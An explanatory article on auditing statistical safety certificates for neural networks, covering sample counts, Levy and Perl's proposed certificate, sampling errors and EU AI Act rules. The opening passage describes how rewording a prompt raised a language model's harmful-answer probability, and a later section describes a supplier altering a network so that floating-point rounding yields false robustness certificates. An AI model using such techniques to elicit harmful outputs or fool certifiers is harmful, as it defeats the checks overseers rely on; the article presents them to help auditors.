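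A valid bound on q(x) for one exact prompt still holds if the user sends that prompt on purpose, as long as the model and its sampling settings stay the same. But the user can try again, and if the violation probability is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 attempts is 63%. The user can also reword the prompt, and the bound does not cover the new version. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none meant to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 under the worst rewording, about 300 million times higher.

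A guarantee can cover every prompt a user might choose if the model accepts only a short list of prompts, rather than any text as a chatbot does. The manufacturing planner accepts only 7,840 part descriptions. For the version trained on half the data, the pruned trees proved that each of the 2,744 parts tested gets a correctly ordered plan with probability at least 0.9, so the guarantee holds even if a user picks the worst of those parts.

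## Audit a finished statistical certificate

Establishing a claim such as "the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹" at 99% confidence takes at least 4.6 billion independent samples, even if none of them fails, but twenty minutes of testing can be enough to refute it. An auditor can first check the sample count, then what counts as a failure, how the developer drew the samples, and whether the tested network is the one in service.

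### A proposed certificate for AI systems

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate of this kind for high-risk AI systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and an input domain, which is the set of input variations the system must withstand. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate using RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA fits a normal curve to the network's confidence in wrong answers, and gRoMA averages RoMA's scores over many images. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

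Regulators in the European Union, China and the United States all classify AI systems by risk, but Levy and Perl argue that no major framework specifies how much risk is acceptable. Developers instead document procedures, such as keeping oversight logs and appointing officers, and no test of the system could prove these documents wrong. If the certificate states a rate and a domain, an outside assessor can test the system again without seeing its weights. Levy and Perl compare choosing the rate to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. They want an authority to make that choice publicly before the system goes into service.

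This argument seems strong, and it doesn't depend on RoMA. A regulator could keep the first stage and require an ordinary zero-failure test in the second. If the limit were one failure in a million images, 4.6 million independent samples would be enough.

Levy and Perl's own example, an automatic emergency braking system, has a far stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, the figure aviation uses for critical functions such as flight control. The example includes no network, test data or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that full validation would need a real system. But they also write that it validates the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, which an example without data can't do.

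To certify conventional avionics software, engineers also review the source code, analyse its control flow and prove that functions are correct. Levy and Perl would replace these checks with sampling, because nobody can read a network's weights the way they read source code. The samples alone would then have to support the figure of 10⁻⁹.

### Count the samples

Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. Only underestimates matter here, so it is

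$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\,(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

The table shows the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that a run without failures can support at 99% confidence.

| Independent samples, no failures | Zero-failure rule | Hoeffding's inequality | Time at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 4.8% | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 million | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15% | 100 seconds |
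| 4.6 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 days |
| 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 7 million years |

In gRoMA, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average over images, so the developer would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ different images of pedestrians. Nobody could collect that many, so every system would fail at this limit. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative and might make developers abandon systems that are safe enough.

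If a report claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from fewer than 4.6 billion samples, part of the claim must rest on an assumption. RoMA assumes a normal curve. With its usual 1,000 perturbations per image, counting alone can show at best that the failure rate is below 0.46%. A limit of 10⁻⁹ is 4.6 million times smaller, and reaching it depends on the normal curve. The fit would be uncertain even if the values were exactly normal. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the failure threshold is about six standard deviations above the mean. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from 1,000 values leaves a 1% chance that a network with a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ appears to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit.

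Levy and Perl acknowledge a more serious danger, that the samples may miss a narrow region of failures and the certificate may then approve an unsafe system. They also cite RoMA's agreement with exact counts to within one percentage point as confirmation that statistical verification is accurate enough for mission-critical use, but that margin is ten million times the limit in their example.

If the values are not normal, the method gives no valid certificate. Levy and Perl suggest exhaustive counting, which is feasible only for small problems, or narrowing the input domain until the values become normal. For a language model, they would test synonyms instead of typing errors. But users would still make typing errors, so the certificate would cover an easier problem than the one that arises in use. Levy and Perl would require the certificate to mark the uncertified inputs, but changing the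 domain to pass the test conflicts with their own rule that the authority fixes the domain in advance.

An auditor with access to the system can also test it on ten million fresh samples, which takes about 17 minutes at 10,000 samples a second. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ or less, as claimed, the chance of seeing any failure is at most 1%, so a single failure is enough to reject the claim. This test will almost certainly catch a network that fails once in a million samples. But a network that fails once in 100 million will pass about nine times in ten, so a run without failures is no reason to accept the claim.

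### Find out what the rate measures

RoMA estimates a probability per perturbed image, but the limit in the braking example is per operating hour. At thirty frames a second, an hour contains 108,000 images. If the network misreads each with probability 10⁻⁹, the chance of misreading at least one image in an hour can be as high as 1 in 9,300.

To keep that chance below 10⁻⁹ no matter how the errors cluster, the error rate per image would have to be below 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Showing this would take 5 × 10¹⁴ samples without a failure, or about 1,600 years of computing at 10,000 samples a second. This limit is probably too strict, since a car can often still brake in time after one misread image, but justifying a looser one requires evidence about how often errors come in bursts. The developer could avoid converting from images to hours by simulating whole hours of driving, but would need 4.6 billion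 of them without a failure.

The same confusion of units affects the way Levy and Perl divide the limit among different conditions. They weight the failure probability under each condition by w, the share of driving in which it occurs, and require

$$\sum_i w_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i) \le 10^{-9}.$$

The left side adds up RoMA's probabilities per image, but the right side is a limit per hour. The idea is useful if both sides use the same unit, because rare conditions need fewer samples. Levy and Perl name three conditions but give only one value, that sensor noise is present during 100% of driving, so the other figures here are invented.

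| Condition | Share of driving | Allowed failure rate | Contribution to the total | Failure-free samples at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 billion |
| Glare | 2% | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 460 million |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 million |

The shares of driving are estimates that the network tests do not check. If glare affects 10% of driving instead of 2%, the total rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ without any change to the network. Glare on a scratched lens might be much worse than glare or a scratch alone, and would need its own row. Three separate limits, each at 99% confidence, guarantee only 97% confidence in their total.

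An auditor should also check which failures the developer left out. gRoMA tests only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation. If the network overlooks the pedestrian in one unaltered image out of 1,000, its failure rate is already a million times the limit, but gRoMA ignores all those images. The braking example covers only images of pedestrians, so it would not detect a car that brakes hard for no reason. RoMA counts a wrong answer only if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Levy and Perl use the same symbol, δ, for this threshold and for the acceptable failure rate, so an auditor should check that a certificate states both.

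### Check how the developer drew the samples

A claim about a failure rate allows some inputs to fail, so it is not subject to Izza and Marques-Silva's objection that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". Their objection concerns strict global robustness, which no useful classifier can meet. The reliability of a failure-rate claim depends on the sampling behind it.

Consecutive video frames are not independent. Suppose a developer tests 4.6 million frames, about 43 hours of video, finds no failures and reports a failure rate below one in a million. If each ten-second scene passes or fails as a whole, the video contains only about 15,000 independent samples, which are only enough to show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An auditor should be suspicious if a report gives the number of frames but not the number of scenes or journeys, or if the recorded failures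 cluster in consecutive frames.

A developer can also reach a large sample count by perturbing a few images many times. Perturbing each of 100 photographs 46 million times gives 4.6 billion samples. If none fail, the average failure rate for those 100 photographs is below 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. But suppose 2% of all pedestrian images are fragile and fail on one perturbation in a hundred. The average failure rate over all images is then 2 × 10⁻⁴, and there is a 13% chance that the 100 photographs include no fragile ones. A claim about all images needs a new image for each perturbation. One camera would take almost five years to collect 4.6 billion frames. A large fleet could collect them faster, but the developer would still have to label them and account for the similarity between neighbouring frames.

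Separate certificates for many images need the same correction as the many starting cells in Racetrack. To be 99% confident that all of 1,000 certificates hold, the developer can allow each test an error probability of 0.001%, which takes 2.5 times as many samples per image as allowing 1%.

Repeated attempts need a correction too. Levy and Perl recommend that a developer whose system fails should retrain it and test again, as part of the normal cycle of software updates. If 50 successive versions each have a true failure rate exactly at the limit, and each test has a 1% error probability, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The developer can keep the total error probability within 1% by allowing 0.5% for the first attempt, 0.25% for the second, and so on. The final report may not mention the failed attempts, so the auditor should ask for the log of every run.

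Retraining also makes the old test samples useless for certification. If the developer trains on the failing images until they pass and repeats the test on the same images, a clean result may show only that the network has learned those images. Levy and Perl suggest targeted retraining, for example on particular angles of glare, but rightly require new samples after any material update. The auditor can enforce this by choosing the random seed after the developer has submitted the final weights. If the failure rate on the new samples is clearly higher than the reported one, the developer may have tuned the network on the test set.

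Even a perfect test covers only the distribution it sampled from. Let r be the largest factor by which any input in the certified domain is more common in service than in the test. Then

$$q_{\text{service}} \le r \, q_{\text{test}} + P(\text{input outside the domain}).$$

If one input in a million falls outside the domain, this bound cannot be lower than one in a million, even if the test established 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl accept that the certificate becomes invalid when conditions change materially, and propose a monitor in the car that detects conditions outside the domain, such as extreme weather, and triggers a safe manoeuvre. But if 1% of driving is outside the domain and the network might fail in all of it, the monitor can miss at most one such case in ten million to keep the risk from these cases at 10⁻⁹, so it would need a certificate almost as demanding as the network's.

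### Compare the tested and deployed networks

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether this rounding can defeat a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. The certifier approves an image if the image's margin exceeds a Lipschitz constant times the size of the allowed perturbation.

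Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image networks. With 32-bit numbers, they occurred only at perturbation sizes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit numbers, the sizes went up to about 0.009. At the sizes used in earlier evaluations, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certificate.

The result was different for networks that a malicious supplier might deliver. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers close to a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding erases part of the small differences that decide the class. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found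 a counterexample within the certified distance. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued, and the search may have missed others. Murray's own certifier, which accounts for a proven limit on the rounding error, rejected every certificate that the search had refuted.

A sampling test runs the network itself, so it includes the effects of rounding, but only for the version under test. If the developer tests a 32-bit version on a server and the car runs a 16-bit version, some images with small margins may change class. The auditor can run a few thousand stored inputs on both versions and compare the scores. If scores differ by up to 0.02, the margin can shift by up to 0.04, and the auditor should recheck every sample with a margin below 0.04. Other inputs could produce larger differences, so running the whole test on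 the car's version is safer.

### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on failures. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A RoMA certificate could at most support a claim of resilience to errors and faults, because Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks. Under the same article, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

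The Act's annex on technical documentation is more useful to an auditor. It requires providers to describe their test data and procedures, name the metrics they used for accuracy and robustness, and keep test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed (European Union, 2024).

These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components used to manage road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

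Article 15 will not apply directly to Levy and Perl's braking system even then. Motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, where the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's own law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, and the 2026 amendment extends a similar duty to more of the civil aviation rules. Levy and Perl also report that EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards, has set up a working group, in coordination with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to find a way to certify neural networks.

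ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on the robustness of neural networks, covers proofs and statistics in separate parts. ISO/IEC (2021) published the overview and ISO/IEC (2023) the part on formal methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of the third part, on statistical methods, and by June 2026 a final version was awaiting approval. According to its abstract, the third part covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. The abstract gives no acceptable failure rate, so regulators and developers will probably still have to choose one.

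### What a report must state

A report that claims a failure rate should state:

- the property, the input distribution, and whether the rate is per image, per journey or per hour
- the number of independent samples, and how many different images and journeys they came from
- the number of failures, with every failing input attached
- the confidence level, and whether it covers one certificate or all of them together
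- the sampling plan, the date the developer fixed it, and the results of all earlier attempts
- any inputs or failures that the developer excluded
- any fitted curve or other assumption, and the rate that the samples support without it
- the exact weights, number format, software and hardware
- the changes that would make the certificate invalid
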